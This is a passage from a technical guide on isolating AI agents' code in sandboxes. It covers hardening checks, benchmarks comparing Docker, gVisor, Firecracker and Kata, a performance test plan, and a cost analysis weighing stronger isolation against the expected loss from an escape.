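`0` or `N` means nesting is off. If the command finds neither file, KVM isn't currently loaded as a module but may load later, so the operator should still set the option. The operator has to run the check after a restart, because Cozystack's users could have the right configuration file but the wrong running setting. An operator who rents virtual machines and needs nesting for Firecracker should ask how quickly the provider patches its hosts.

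3. Give the guest only the devices it needs. A script that makes charts needs a disk and perhaps a network card, but no display, sound or USB. To test this, list the devices inside the guest and compare them with a written list of what the job needs. Then use `ps` on the host to read the VMM's startup options, since a device may be present even if the guest has no driver for it.

4. Don't share host folders. Copy the customer's file into the sandbox, or put it on a disk image, and copy only the result out. To test this, create a file with an unusual name in each host folder that matters, then search for that name inside the sandbox. The sandbox also shouldn't contain Docker's control socket, which can let a program start new containers on the host. If a product can't work without a shared folder, make it read-only where possible and try to write to it from inside.

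5. Keep standing credentials out. A task that needs a database should get a password that works only for that task and expires soon afterwards. To test this, inspect the environment variables, the home folder and the place where Kubernetes normally puts its access token. Then try to reach the cloud provider's metadata service, from which programs on a rented machine can often obtain the machine's own credentials. The request should fail. Some teams also leave a fake password in the sandbox and set an alarm for anyone who tries to use it, which helps detect an attack that the other controls missed.

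6. Block egress by default and allow connections only to hardened services. Each permitted proxy or package server should run on a separate machine, with current patches, few privileges and its own list of permitted destinations. From the sandbox, try to reach an outside server that isn't on the list, first by name and then by number, over both versions of the internet protocol. Check that name lookups can't carry data out either. Every attempt should fail and appear in the logs. Then repeat the attempts from the proxy's machine, to see what an attacker could reach after taking it over.

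7. Use one sandbox per session and delete it afterwards. A shorter session gives an attacker less time, and the next customer gets a clean machine. To test this, leave a marked file and a background process in one session, end it, and look for both in the next. Run two customers' sessions at the same time as well and try to connect from one to the other. If a customer can save a session and return to it, confirm that no other account can open the saved copy.

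## Measuring the slowdown on your own workload

A service that gives every session a new sandbox has to wait for each one to start, and the code inside may then run more slowly than it would in an ordinary container. Guides often reduce this to a single figure, which hides large differences. In tests for *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper that introduces a rival sandbox called Edera, gVisor took about 20% longer than Docker to start a container but nearly 15 times as long in a web-server test. An operator should measure five costs separately:

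| Cost | What to measure | Tasks that suffer most |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Time from asking for a new sandbox to the first instruction of the task | Short commands that each get a new sandbox |
| Processor overhead | Time for a long calculation that uses no files | Simulations and statistics |
| System-call overhead | Time for each request to the kernel | Builds, package installs and test suites |
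| File and network throughput | Data moved per second, and the delay for one small read or new connection | Databases, web servers and large files |
| Memory per sandbox | Growth in the host's memory use for each sandbox added | Services with many idle sessions |

### Cold start, and where "125 ms" comes from

Firecracker's specification allows at most 125 ms between the command that starts a configured virtual machine and the launch of init, the guest's first program. Many guides repeat this figure as the time a Firecracker microVM takes to start. For instance, tianpan.co (2026) puts a cold boot below 125 ms without describing a test. The figure excludes the time to start and configure Firecracker beforehand, and to load Python, its packages and the customer's file afterwards.

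Agache and colleagues measured microVM boot times in 2020 on an Amazon server with 48 processor cores and 384 GB of memory. Each microVM had one virtual processor, 256 MB of memory, no network card and an init program that only reported that it had started. Of the microVMs configured in advance, 99% booted within 146 ms when launched 50 at a time, and within 153 ms when launched 100 at a time.

Those results depend on a guest kernel with almost every driver removed. The standard Ubuntu 18.04 kernel took 900 ms longer to start, partly because it waited for old devices that Firecracker doesn't have. A network card added about 20 ms. Curated SQL's *Launching Linux VMs with Firecracker* quotes the programmer Julia Evans, who estimated that ordinary Ubuntu guests took two to three seconds to boot when she tried them on Firecracker. She hadn't timed them closely, but her guests were probably more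 like a full agent environment than Amazon's were.

*Goldilocks Isolation* timed complete container starts on a physical server with eight cores and 16 GB of memory. With the container images already on the machine, the average over five runs was 572 ms for Docker, 684 ms for gVisor, 1.9 seconds for Kata Containers and 2.4 seconds for Firecracker. The Firecracker result is about 20 times the advertised 125 ms, mainly because the paper timed more of the startup, which would be true whoever ran the test. Because the paper's figures come from a vendor, *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a security comparison, does not treat them as authoritative. That caution is sensible when choosing between products.

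Docker's start time also varies a lot. Khan timed the same small container 50 times on each of three systems in *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026). Wang and Zheng, who made the lightweight sandbox Sandlock, timed a one-word `echo` command on a workstation with a Ryzen 5 processor. Sandlock took about 6 ms, and Docker took about 44 times as long.

| Source | Machine | Docker start |
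|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zheng | Workstation with a fast SSD | About 260 ms |
| *Goldilocks Isolation* | Physical server, running Edera's hypervisor | About 380 ms |
| Khan | Rented machine with an SSD | 568 ms |
| *Goldilocks Isolation* | The same physical server, running ordinary Linux with KVM | 572 ms |
| Khan | Rented machine with a hard disk | 1,157 ms |
| Khan | Mac running Docker Desktop | 1,528 ms |

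A 100 ms difference between two sandboxes means little unless someone tested both on the same machine. Wang and Zheng's feature comparison lists about 200 ms for gVisor and 100 ms for Firecracker but reports no measurements behind them.

Khan also found that creating the namespaces took about 8 ms, less than 1.5% of a Docker start. Most of the time went on Docker's other work, such as preparing the container's files. On the SSD, a 155 MB image started as quickly as one of a few megabytes. Repeating the test on a Mac can give misleading results. Khan's starts with empty caches appeared faster than those with full ones, because his command to clear the caches didn't reach the virtual machine in which Docker Desktop runs.

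The time a data-analysis script spends loading packages depends heavily on where they are stored. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, started a container whose image contained three large Python packages: pandas, PyTorch and NLTK. When the host had no copy of the image, the container took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the packages. Importing a package already on disk took between 1 and 7.3 seconds, depending on the package and whether Python had compiled it in advance. Restoring a snapshot with the package already in memory took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

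Readie runs every sandbox in gVisor and keeps a small set of snapshots that many scripts can share. Restoring a snapshot takes about 0.32 seconds plus 3.1 ms per megabyte, so a 100 MB snapshot needs roughly 0.6 seconds. Across 1,535 test scripts, average startup was about 17 seconds when the sandbox installed packages on request, 4.9 seconds with one large shared image and 0.8 seconds with Readie. The study doesn't compare gVisor with ordinary containers, but its results suggest that an operator with slow starts should address package loading before attributing the delay to isolation.

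To measure a cold start, the operator should start timing when the service receives the request and stop when the host receives the task's first line of output, which the script should print after importing its packages. Both times should come from the host's clock, because a guest's clock can be wrong just after it resumes from a snapshot. The operator should run one series with the image already on the host and another without it.

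A service can hide much of the delay with a warm pool, a set of sandboxes started in advance and kept idle. Amazon does this for Lambda because even 125 ms is too slow when a customer is waiting. Agache and colleagues calculate the average pool size by multiplying the number of new sandboxes needed per second by the seconds each takes to start. At eight new sandboxes per second, the pool needs one microVM if each takes 125 ms to start, or about 19 if each takes 2.4 seconds. Sudden bursts of requests require a larger pool.

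### Processor overhead

Pure calculation runs at almost the same speed in every common sandbox, because the program's instructions run directly on the processor. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) found no meaningful difference between the sandboxes it tested, including gVisor and Firecracker, on a calculation that made no system calls. A matrix multiplication also ran at similar speeds in all of them.

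*Goldilocks Isolation* agrees with this except in one case. In a test that searched for prime numbers on four processors, Docker, gVisor and Kata finished within half a percent of each other, but Firecracker ran at almost exactly half their speed. The paper suggests that the software that started Firecracker made poor use of the four virtual processors. That seems right, since a result so close to half looks more like idle processors than a general slowdown. Running `nproc` in the guest shows how many processors it has, and a single-processor test would help distinguish the two explanations.

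Processor limits can distort the comparison too. Khan limited a Docker container to half a processor, but it used an average of 60.5% of a processor on the SSD machine and 71.6% under Docker Desktop, where some readings exceeded 200%. A program can look faster in one sandbox because the limit is enforced less strictly there. The operator should first compare the sandboxes without a limit, then repeat the test with the production limits and check how much processor time each sandbox received.

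Security settings belong in the test as well. When Amazon moved Lambda to Firecracker, it also turned off hyper-threading, which changed the timing of some programs and exposed small bugs in Amazon's own software and in a widely used Java library. A test with hyper-threading on won't show how the host will behave if the operator turns it off in production.

### System-call overhead

gVisor slows programs that make many system calls, because each call has to pass through the Sentry. *Goldilocks Isolation* timed three common calls, including the ones that create a process and start a program. gVisor was slower than Docker, while Firecracker and Kata were faster. Virtualization doesn't make an ordinary system call quicker, so the microVMs' lead probably came from differences between the kernels. Still, the test gives no reason to expect a microVM to slow these calls down.

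The paper also timed a build of the Linux kernel, which is closer to a coding agent's work. Edera took 5% longer than Docker and was "59% faster than gVisor". gVisor took about 1.7 times as long as Docker if that figure compares speeds, or about 2.6 times as long if it means that Edera's time was 59% shorter. Either way, an agent that builds software all day would be noticeably slower in gVisor.

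Kata handled system calls quickly but was nearly as slow as gVisor in the build, so something else must have delayed it. Possible causes include file sharing between the host and the guest, and memory, since the test allowed each system 16 GB, all that the server had. The build needed too much memory to run at all in the paper's Firecracker setup. An operator who looked only at the system-call results would have expected Kata to build software quickly.

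*The True Cost of Containing* (2019) and *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (2020) both appeared before gVisor adopted Systrap and directfs, so their gVisor results shouldn't be used to estimate the slowdown under today's default settings.

To find out whether system calls matter for a task, an engineer can run it in the current container with the `time` command:

```
time make -j8
```

The output separates "user" time, which the processor spent running the program, from "sys" time, which it spent in the kernel. Dividing "sys" by the sum of the two gives only a rough idea of the kernel's share, because "sys" also includes memory management and neither number includes time spent waiting for a disk. A tracing tool such as `strace` can count system calls, but it slows each one down, which makes it unsuitable for timing.

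Tests that repeat one system call a million times can also mislead. A tight loop benefits almost immediately from the way Systrap rewrites calls, while a build that starts thousands of short programs may benefit much less.

### File and network throughput

Throughput is the amount of data a sandbox can move in a second, and latency is the delay for one operation. A sandbox can do well on one and badly on the other. In Amazon's 2020 tests, a single small read from a Firecracker disk took only 49 microseconds longer than on the physical machine. But Firecracker handled requests one at a time, so it managed about 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. That limit would noticeably slow a busy database, but not a script that opens one spreadsheet.

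Firecracker's write speeds in those tests were inflated because that version didn't yet force data onto the physical disk. The engineers also planned to remove the one-at-a-time limit, so an operator needs new measurements from the version they intend to run. Firecracker's network connection carried about 15 gigabits per second, compared with 44 for the host. That is still far more than most agents need, and Amazon hadn't found it limiting in production.

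gVisor's slowdown depends heavily on the task. A test in *Goldilocks Isolation* sent 10,000 requests to nginx, a common web server, and recorded 15 ms for Docker and 220 ms for gVisor. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that for healthcare agents running in gVisor, opening a network connection took 2 to 5 ms longer and reading a file from start to finish was about 20% to 40% slower. Users barely noticed, because the model took 500 to 3,000 ms to respond and the agents rarely had to wait for a file.

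The same reasoning wouldn't work for a coding agent that waits for a long build after every change. The guide at tianpan.co puts gVisor's overhead at 10% to 30% for file-heavy or network-heavy work, again without giving test conditions. The nginx result is far outside that range and the healthcare result is partly inside it, so the range is a poor basis for a decision.

Docker may also slow a workload down. Wang and Zheng tested Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. With Sandlock, it handled 75,200 writes per second, compared with 75,500 without a sandbox. With Docker, it ran at about 76% of the unsandboxed speed, and the slowest 1% of requests took about three times as long. A company that already uses Docker should therefore compare a new sandbox with Docker, because a comparison with an unsandboxed program would exaggerate the slowdown from switching.

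Sandlock's Redis test used its simplest rules. When Sandlock has to check the destination of each message, a short exchange between two programs takes 55 microseconds instead of 20. The difference is trivial compared with a call to a language model, but because the rules affect speed, a network test should include the ones the operator will use in production.

Where a file is stored can affect speed more than the sandbox does. Khan wrote a 256 MB file to a container's normal layered file system and then to a volume, which is storage attached separately. On the SSD machine, the median speed was 1.1 MB per second on the layered file system and 194 MB per second on the volume. The layered file system's average was higher than its median, at 21.4 MB per second, because Linux sometimes reported a write as finished when the data was still in memory. This is an extreme result from one type of rented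 machine, and Khan found that creating 500 small files was faster on the layered file system. An operator should use the same kind of storage in every test and make sure the data reaches the disk before stopping the timer.

### Memory per sandbox, and where "5 MB" comes from

The claim that a microVM needs only 5 MB also comes from Firecracker's specification, which limits the additional memory used by Firecracker's own threads to 5 MiB, excluding the guest's memory. Agache and colleagues measured an overhead of about 3 MB for Firecracker, 13 MB for Cloud Hypervisor and 131 MB for QEMU. They added up the memory that belonged only to the VMM's process and subtracted the guest's configured memory.

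A running sandbox also needs memory for the guest kernel, Python, its packages and the customer's data. A guide that gives a higher figure, such as 45 MB per instance, can be just as correct if it includes some of that guest memory. For 200 sandboxes, 5 MB each comes to 1 GB and 45 MB each to 9 GB. If each guest has 256 MB and uses all of it, the total is about 51 GB, and an operator who planned for 1 GB would quickly run out of memory.

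The configured size can overestimate memory use, though, because the host normally allocates memory only when the guest first uses it. Amazon has tested promising guests more than 20 times the host's available memory and processor capacity, and has used ratios of up to 10 in production without problems. This works for Lambda because its customers' workloads are unrelated and rarely peak together. The same ratio would be too risky for a company whose customers all run reports on Monday morning.

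A better way to measure memory is to start 50 or 100 identical sandboxes, run a typical task in each, and divide the growth in the host's memory use by the number of sandboxes. Measuring right after boot would miss the memory used by packages and data. The operator should also measure again after the sandboxes have been idle, since a guest may keep memory it no longer needs. Ordinary containers need the same test because identical copies may not share memory. Khan found that three identical nginx containers used three times as much memory as one.

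Sandboxes on the same host can also slow each other down. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one sandbox that kept allocating memory and added another seven, one every ten minutes, to create load. As the load grew, allocation slowed in ordinary containers and in gVisor, which was slower than the containers from the start. Firecracker's speed stayed steady because the guest had already obtained its memory from the host and could reuse it. Testing one sandbox on an idle machine would miss this advantage. But memory that a guest keeps isn't available to its neighbours, so fewer sandboxes fit on each host.

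### What the delays add to a task

Suppose an agent spends 8 seconds of a turn waiting for the model and 2 seconds running tools. A 125 ms sandbox start makes this 10-second turn 1.25% longer, which nobody is likely to notice. A 2.4-second start, as measured for the complete Firecracker container, makes it 24% longer. But if the agent uses one sandbox for a session of 20 such turns, the 2.4 seconds add only 1.2% to the session.

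A slowdown in the tools recurs in every turn. If they run 30% slower, each turn takes 0.6 seconds (6%) longer. Over the 20 turns this adds 12 seconds, five times as much as the single slow start. For long sessions, execution speed therefore matters more than boot time.

Sivaraman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they recorded an agent's code on 1,084 data-analysis tasks and reran it in different sandboxes. Readie cut total startup time from 1.23 hours to 0.14. This made complete runs 13 times faster on a collection of short questions, but only 1.2 times faster on two collections with longer code. These totals don't include the model's thinking time, so a person using the agent would see a smaller improvement.

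Little evidence exists on how fast microVM tools run on Macs. Prasakis reports no timings for SideKernel or its competitors, so SideKernel's high score for features doesn't mean it is fast. In his informal survey, 4 of the 33 people who had used a sandbox said it was slow or slowed their machine. Twice as many complained about networking, and just as many about having to set up their tools again.

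Builds are where the slowdown can become serious. If *s* is the share of a task's time spent in system calls and *k* is how many times slower those calls become, then:

```
new time = old time × (1 − s + s × k)
```

A 60-second build that spends 30% of its time in system calls takes 60 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 3) = 96 seconds if those calls become three times slower, which is 60% longer. If it spends only 5% of its time in system calls, it takes 66 seconds, or 10% longer. If the build in the 30% case is part of a turn with 8 seconds of model time, the whole turn grows from 68 seconds to 104, or about 53%, so the model time only slightly reduces the percentage slowdown.

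The formula assumes that the time in system calls adds to the rest. In a parallel build, one process can often continue while another waits, so the real increase may be smaller. Slower file access could make it larger. The formula can help an engineer decide which tasks to test, but the measured time is a better basis for choosing a sandbox.

### A short test plan

A small team can probably finish a useful comparison in a few days.

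1. Choose 20 to 30 real tasks. Include the most common ones, the slowest ones, a package install and at least one full build. Test complete sessions as well as single commands, because the first command doesn't show everything an agent will need. In about 31% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent imported new packages after its first turn.

2. Record the code once and run the same recording in every sandbox. If the model writes new code each time, a difference in speed may come from the model's choices. The team should also check that the outputs match, since a sandbox can look fast because a task failed early.

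3. Compare each candidate with the container in use now. Use the same host, storage, processor limits and packages, and turn on the security settings planned for production, including the firewall rules. Alternate between the sandboxes instead of testing one in the morning and the other in the afternoon, because other customers' work on a rented machine can change its speed during the day.

4. Report the median and the slowest 1% of runs. The median shows a typical user's wait, while the slowest runs show who will complain. A hundred runs contain only one in the slowest 1%, so short tasks need at least a thousand. For a long build, 20 or 30 runs may have to do, and the team should then report the slowest run instead of claiming to know the slowest 1%. Unfamiliar tasks deserve a separate result. When Sivaraman and colleagues gave Readie scripts from a different source, average startup rose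 from 0.77 to 1.86 seconds, but the time within which 95% of scripts had started rose from 1.57 to 7.07 seconds.

5. Run many sandboxes at once. Start with one, then increase the number in steps until the host is as full as it would be on a busy day. Record the times and the host's memory at every step. Include a burst of simultaneous starts, since a service may receive many requests together after an outage.

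6. Decide beforehand what slowdown is acceptable. For example, the team might accept a median turn that is 5% longer and a build that is 25% longer. If a candidate misses the limit, find out which of the five costs is responsible before rejecting it. A warm pool or a snapshot can fix a slow start, and different storage may fix slow file access. A build that spends much of its time in system calls is a good reason to try a microVM instead of gVisor.

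## Working out what the stronger boundary costs

Once a team has measured how much extra memory and time a stronger sandbox uses, it can convert the results into a yearly cost and compare that with the expected loss from an escape. The cost should include extra hosts, idle sandboxes in a warm pool, any premium for machines that allow virtualization, engineering time, and the time users spend waiting.

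### A worked example

This example uses invented figures to keep the arithmetic simple. A service runs 2,000 sandboxes at all times. Each currently runs in a container that uses 512 MB, and each host has 256 GB free for sandboxes. One host holds 512 sandboxes, so the service needs 4 hosts.

Suppose a microVM adds 64 MB to each sandbox, mostly for the guest kernel. Each host then holds 455 sandboxes, so four hosts hold 1,820 and the service needs a fifth to run all 2,000. At $5 per host-hour, the extra host costs 8,760 × $5 = $43,800 a year. If the move also takes $100,000 of engineering time, the first-year total is $143,800, or about $72 per sandbox.

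Memory per sandbox rose by 12.5%, but the number of hosts rose by 25% because hosts can only be rented whole. In this fleet, any overhead from 13 MB to 143 MB per sandbox requires exactly one extra host, so there is no need to measure it to the nearest megabyte. With 1,800 sandboxes instead of 2,000, the microVMs would still fit on 4 hosts, and there would be no extra hardware cost.

*Agent Runtime Isolation* estimates that gVisor uses roughly 10 MB more than an ordinary Docker container and Kata Containers roughly 20 MB more. By those figures, gVisor would just fit on the original 4 hosts, but Kata wouldn't. A margin of 2 MB is too small to decide the choice of boundary, especially since 4 full hosts leave no room for one to fail. An operator who keeps a spare host would go from 5 hosts to 6, at the same extra cost.

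The $5 rate is also somewhat high for some rented machines. One AWS pricing example lists a machine with 4 virtual processors and 16 GB at $0.1632 an hour, so 256 GB would cost about $2.61 an hour. At that rate, the extra host costs about $22,900 a year and the total falls to $122,900. Halving the hardware price lowers the total by only about 15%, because most of the total is engineering time.

### Larger fleets and busy processors

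A fleet of 20,000 sandboxes needs 40 hosts with containers and 44 with microVMs. The extra hosts cost $175,200, but the team doesn't need ten times as many engineers to build the same images. If engineering still costs $100,000, the total is $275,200, or about $14 per sandbox. Even if engineering cost twice as much, the total would be under $19 per sandbox.

Other fleets run out of processor time before they run out of memory. Suppose each host can keep up with only 400 busy sandboxes, so the service needs 5 hosts. The extra 64 MB doesn't increase that number, because all 400 microVMs fit in each host's memory. Slower processing could, however. Google Cloud warns that virtual machines nested inside its rented ones may lose 10% or more of their performance on calculations, and possibly more on file and network work. With a 10% loss, each host handles 360 sandboxes and the service needs a sixth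 host.

| Fleet | Hosts with containers | Hosts with microVMs | Extra hosts, per year | Total with $100,000 of engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 sandboxes, memory runs out first | 4 | 5 | $43,800 | $143,800 |
| 20,000 sandboxes, memory runs out first | 40 | 44 | $175,200 | $275,200 |
| 2,000 sandboxes, processors run out first | 5 | 5 | $0 | $100,000 |
| The same, with a 10% loss from nesting | 5 | 6 | $43,800 | $143,800 |

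gVisor can be the more expensive choice on a fleet like this. If the sandboxes mostly build software, and the builds take 30% more processor time in gVisor, each host handles 307 sandboxes and the service needs 7 hosts. That is two more than with containers, at $87,600 a year, and it could be two more than with microVMs.

### How many sandboxes to keep warm

The average number of sandboxes being prepared at once is the number of requests per second multiplied by the preparation time in seconds, a calculation Amazon uses for Lambda. With 20 requests a second and 0.5 seconds of preparation each, the average is 10.

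A pool of 10 would be too small, because requests don't arrive evenly. Suppose they arrive at random and the service starts a replacement each time a customer takes a sandbox. With 10 sandboxes in the pool, including those still starting, no sandbox would be ready for more than half of requests. That share would fall to about 8% with 15 sandboxes and roughly 1 in 300 with 20. Doubling the average is a reasonable start for this service, but the right multiple depends on the traffic. A service with 2 requests a second has only one sandbox starting on average, and needs a pool of about 5 for the same result. The Kubernetes example in *Agent Runtime Isolation* also has a minimum of 5.

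Operators have to plan capacity for bursts separately. If 100 customers have scheduled a report for nine o'clock, a pool of 20 leaves 80 waiting half a second. That hardly matters for a scheduled report, so the operator can save the money a larger pool would cost. A shortfall matters more when preparation is slow. The same guide cites a test from January 2026 in which a pool of virtual machines cut the delay per request from 8.7 seconds to 0.5.

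In the example, keeping 20 idle microVMs would add no cost, because the five hosts have room for 275 more. The capacity they use is about 4% of a host, worth roughly $1,900 a year. If each sandbox installed its packages on request and took 17 seconds to prepare, an average of 340 would be in preparation at once, and the service would need a sixth host. Putting the packages in the image would save the $43,800 a year which that host costs.

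A pool also has to match what customers ask for. If the same traffic is split evenly between five images, one for each programming language, each image needs its own pool of 7 or 8, and the total rises from 20 to nearly 40.

Lambda customers can buy a warm pool directly. AWS charges $0.0000041667 per gigabyte-second to keep an ordinary Lambda function ready, a quarter of the normal price of running it. Keeping ten gigabytes ready all year costs about $1,300, before any charge for running code. Running code is cheaper on functions kept ready, so a warm pool saves money overall if its functions are busy more than 60% of the time.

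### Machines that allow virtualization

Until February 2026, running microVMs on Amazon EC2 meant renting a whole physical server. Akaike, in *I tried nested virtualization which is now available*, notes that even the smallest was expensive compared with other types. A company whose 100 sandboxes needed about 56 GB in total could end up paying for a server several times too large.

Amazon added nested virtualization to some ordinary machines on 12 February 2026. The feature costs nothing extra, according to AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances*. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Nested Virtualization on EC2 Instances* (2026) lists three supported families of machine at launch, and the list has grown since. The blog post *Revisiting Google Cloud Performance for KVM-based CI* (2026), published a day after the launch, still describes Amazon's physical servers as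 the only option there, "too expensive and inelastic" for automated software tests.

This weakens the cost argument that Tan and colleagues made for gVisor in April, two months after Amazon's change. Avoiding physical servers can still save money elsewhere. Google doesn't support nested virtualization on its E2 machines or on those with AMD or ARM processors, so an operator who uses them would have to move to other machines. According to the February post, Google's managed services, including Cloud Run and its Kubernetes service, also gave containers no access to KVM, so its writer could only use virtual machines he managed himself.

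Nesting also has hidden costs. AWS advises customers with strict speed requirements to consider physical servers instead, and makes customers responsible for securing the hypervisor inside the rented machine. An operator should add the measured loss of capacity to the total cost, as in the last row of the fleet table, and include the engineering time spent patching the hypervisor.

### Engineering time

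At an assumed $100 an hour, $100,000 pays for 1,000 hours, or about half of one person's working year. The team might spend half of those hours on one-time work: building guest images, writing the service that starts microVMs, and rebuilding the network rules and monitoring. The other half would recur every year, as engineers patch guest kernels, replace old snapshots and investigate failed jobs. The second year would then cost $50,000 in engineering and $93,800 in total.

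These hours are the least certain figure in the sum. A team that already uses Kubernetes may need far fewer if it switches to Kata Containers through a runtime class, while a team that builds its own Firecracker service with snapshots and resumable sessions could easily need several times as many.

gVisor takes engineering time as well. Besides running their 74,000 comparisons, Tan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 representative failures in depth. At an assumed four hours each, that alone is 400 hours, or $40,000. The failures were concentrated in a few projects, and one fix often repaired hundreds of test cases, so the cost depends more on how varied the programs are than on how many sandboxes run. A company whose customers only analyse spreadsheets would find fewer surprises than Tencent did.

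For an operator who has already accepted gVisor as the minimum, the cost that matters is what microVMs add over gVisor. If gVisor would need $40,000 of debugging and fit on the original 4 hosts, that difference is $103,800 in the first year, rather than the full $143,800.

### The time users spend waiting

Users lose time when code runs slowly. In the earlier example, slower system calls lengthened a build from 60 seconds to 96. If 200 developers each run ten such builds a day, 250 days a year, the extra 36 seconds add up to 5,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that time is worth $500,000, more than three times the cost of the microVMs.

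That sum assumes every developer waits while an agent works. Many will be doing something else, and if they wait only a tenth of the time, the cost is $50,000. The operator needs a realistic estimate of this share, because it can change the decision. For a public service, customers are the ones who wait, and the operator loses money only if some of them leave.

This delay counts mainly against gVisor, so a company whose agents build software all day may find microVMs cheaper overall.

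### What providers charge

A company can also buy sandboxes from a provider, which then does most of the maintenance. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's Lambda MicroVMs use Firecracker, Microsoft's Azure uses virtual machines based on its own Hyper-V, and Google's Agent Sandbox uses gVisor.

Providers price sandboxes in different units. Most charge by the vCPU, a virtual processor that usually corresponds to half a physical core, while Modal charges by the whole core. Some bill for the processor time a sandbox uses, and others for what the customer has reserved. The table below converts all prices to a sandbox with 2 vCPUs and 4 GB of memory, open for one hour. One column assumes the processors are busy for the full hour, and the other assumes they are busy for 6 minutes while the agent spends the rest of the hour waiting for its model, with the 4 GB still in use.

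E2B rents out sandboxes for AI agents. These sandboxes run on Firecracker, according to *Agent Runtime Isolation*. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* covers Code Interpreter, which runs agents' code in microVMs. The rates for Lambda MicroVMs and Northflank come from *AWS Lambda MicroVMs pricing vs Northflank* (Adeboye, 2026), which Northflank published to promote its own service.

| Service | Boundary | Busy all hour | Busy for 6 minutes |
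|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | gVisor | $0.238 | $0.126 |
| E2B | MicroVM | $0.166 | $0.166 |
| AWS Code Interpreter | MicroVM | $0.217 | $0.056 |
| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | MicroVM | $0.252 | $0.252 |
| Northflank | MicroVM or gVisor | $0.067 | $0.067 |

These are list prices from mid to late 2026, excluding storage, network traffic and discounts. For a busy hour, the gVisor service costs more than E2B and Code Interpreter and less than Lambda MicroVMs. For an hour spent mostly waiting, Code Interpreter is cheapest because it doesn't charge for an idle processor. But it charges for the highest memory use so far in the session, so a script that briefly loads a huge file makes the rest of the session more expensive.

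Customers can cut some of these costs by pausing sandboxes. E2B stops charging for a sandbox while it is paused. Lambda also stops charging for compute when a MicroVM is paused, but by Adeboye's figures, saving and restoring 2 GB costs $0.08. A running microVM with 2 GB and one vCPU costs about $0.126 an hour, so a pause has to last at least 38 minutes to save money.

Adeboye's main example, which he takes from AWS, undercounts the cost of pausing. In the AWS version, a developer's sandbox pauses six times a day, but Adeboye includes the charges for only one pause. Including all six raises the daily cost from $0.56 to about $1.00.

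### How much of the price is isolation

The boundary itself accounts for very little of the price. At E2B's rates, an extra 64 MB for a guest kernel would cost $0.001 an hour, less than 1% of the $0.166 in the table. Code Interpreter's bill explicitly includes system overhead, and the same 64 MB would cost even less there. In the worked example, the extra host adds $0.0025 per sandbox-hour, or $0.0082 with the engineering time.

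Northflank charges the same rates for Kata Containers, Firecracker and gVisor. swerdlow.dev's *Sandbox Pricing Calculator* lists identical rates for E2B and Daytona. Thunder Compute, which competes with Daytona, says Daytona uses standard Docker containers. If that is right, customers can pay the same for E2B's microVM as for Daytona's ordinary container, which the rule of thumb forbids.

Other parts of the price are easier to explain. Modal charges three times its base rate for sandboxes because it promises not to interrupt them to free up capacity, so two-thirds of its price in the table is unrelated to gVisor. How a provider bills for processor time matters just as much. Cloudflare's *New CPU Pricing for Containers and Sandboxes* (2025) announced a switch from charging for reserved processor time to charging for use. In Cloudflare's example of a sandbox that uses a fifth of its processor,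 the switch cuts the hourly processor charge from $0.072 to about $0.014.

Prices also change for reasons that customers can't see. Vercel's *Pricing and Limits* listed memory for the hosting company's sandboxes at $0.0106 per gigabyte-hour in November 2025. Vercel had quadrupled that rate by March 2026 and halved the new rate by September, while the processor rate stayed at $0.128 an hour. The cost of isolation probably didn't rise and fall like that.

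AWS Lambda charges extra to keep different tenants of the same function in separate environments, which is the closest thing to a listed price for isolation. In AWS's example, a platform with 1,000 tenants pays $33.40 a month for this option on top of about $335, or 10% more. But Lambda functions already run in microVMs, so the fee covers creating more microVMs, not the boundary around each one.

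A product's price also covers spare capacity, support, staff and profit. Providers don't publish these separately, so a buyer can't work out how much each one adds. A high price is therefore not evidence of a strong boundary, and a buyer has to ask the provider which boundary the product uses.

### Building or buying

In the worked example, building the whole microVM service costs $319,000 in the first year, with $219,000 going to five hosts and $100,000 to engineering. If each sandbox uses a tenth of a vCPU on average and 576 MB, running 2,000 of them all year at Code Interpreter's rates costs about $250,000, so buying is cheaper. For 20,000 sandboxes, buying costs about $2.5 million and building about $2.03 million. The company might reasonably build its own service at that size, because the engineering cost stays the same and is divided among more sandboxes.

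The wrong billing model can cost more than this difference. With E2B's default sandbox, which reserves 2 vCPUs and 512 MB, the fleet of 2,000 would cost about $1.9 million a year if nobody paused any of them. Modal bills for at least an eighth of a core per sandbox, so the same fleet would cost at least $520,000 a year there. Both services would compare much better with self-hosting for customers who open a sandbox for five minutes and close it, because they charge those customers nothing for the rest of the day, while an operator's own hosts keep running.

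A small company with irregular traffic should usually buy a microVM service. Buying one avoids most of the engineering time, which was the largest part of the $143,800, and the company doesn't have to accept a weaker boundary to get a low price.

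## Weighing that cost against the cost of an escape

Companies that build microVM sandboxes often argue that strong isolation costs much less than cleaning up after an incident. Unikraft, which sells microVM hosting, warns in *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* that the choice of boundary shows up later as "either a security incident or an eye-watering cloud bill". Bhardwaj makes a similar comparison in warning about lost trust.

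Neither argument includes the likelihood of an incident. An escape that costs $5 million but happens once in a thousand years costs an average of $5,000 a year, so spending $143,800 a year to prevent it would make no sense. If the same escape happened once in ten years, it would cost an average of $500,000 a year, and the boundary would be well worth the money.

### The break-even loss

A stronger boundary pays for itself if:

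```
yearly cost < (old escape probability − new escape probability) × loss per escape
```

Both probabilities are for the whole fleet over one year. The break-even loss is the yearly cost divided by the reduction in probability. The boundary is worth paying for if an escape would cost more than that.

In the example of 2,000 sandboxes, microVMs cost $43,800 a year for an extra host, or $143,800 in the first year with engineering time. Suppose they cut the chance of an escape from 5% a year to 1%. The break-even loss in the first year is $143,800 ÷ 0.04, or about $3.6 million. In the second year, the total cost falls to $93,800 and the break-even loss to about $2.3 million. An operator whose engineers have time to spare might count only the host, which gives a break-even loss of about $1.1 million.

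The 5% and 1% are invented, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Cut in yearly escape probability | Break-even at $43,800 | At $93,800 | At $143,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 1% | $1.1 million | $2.3 million | $3.6 million |
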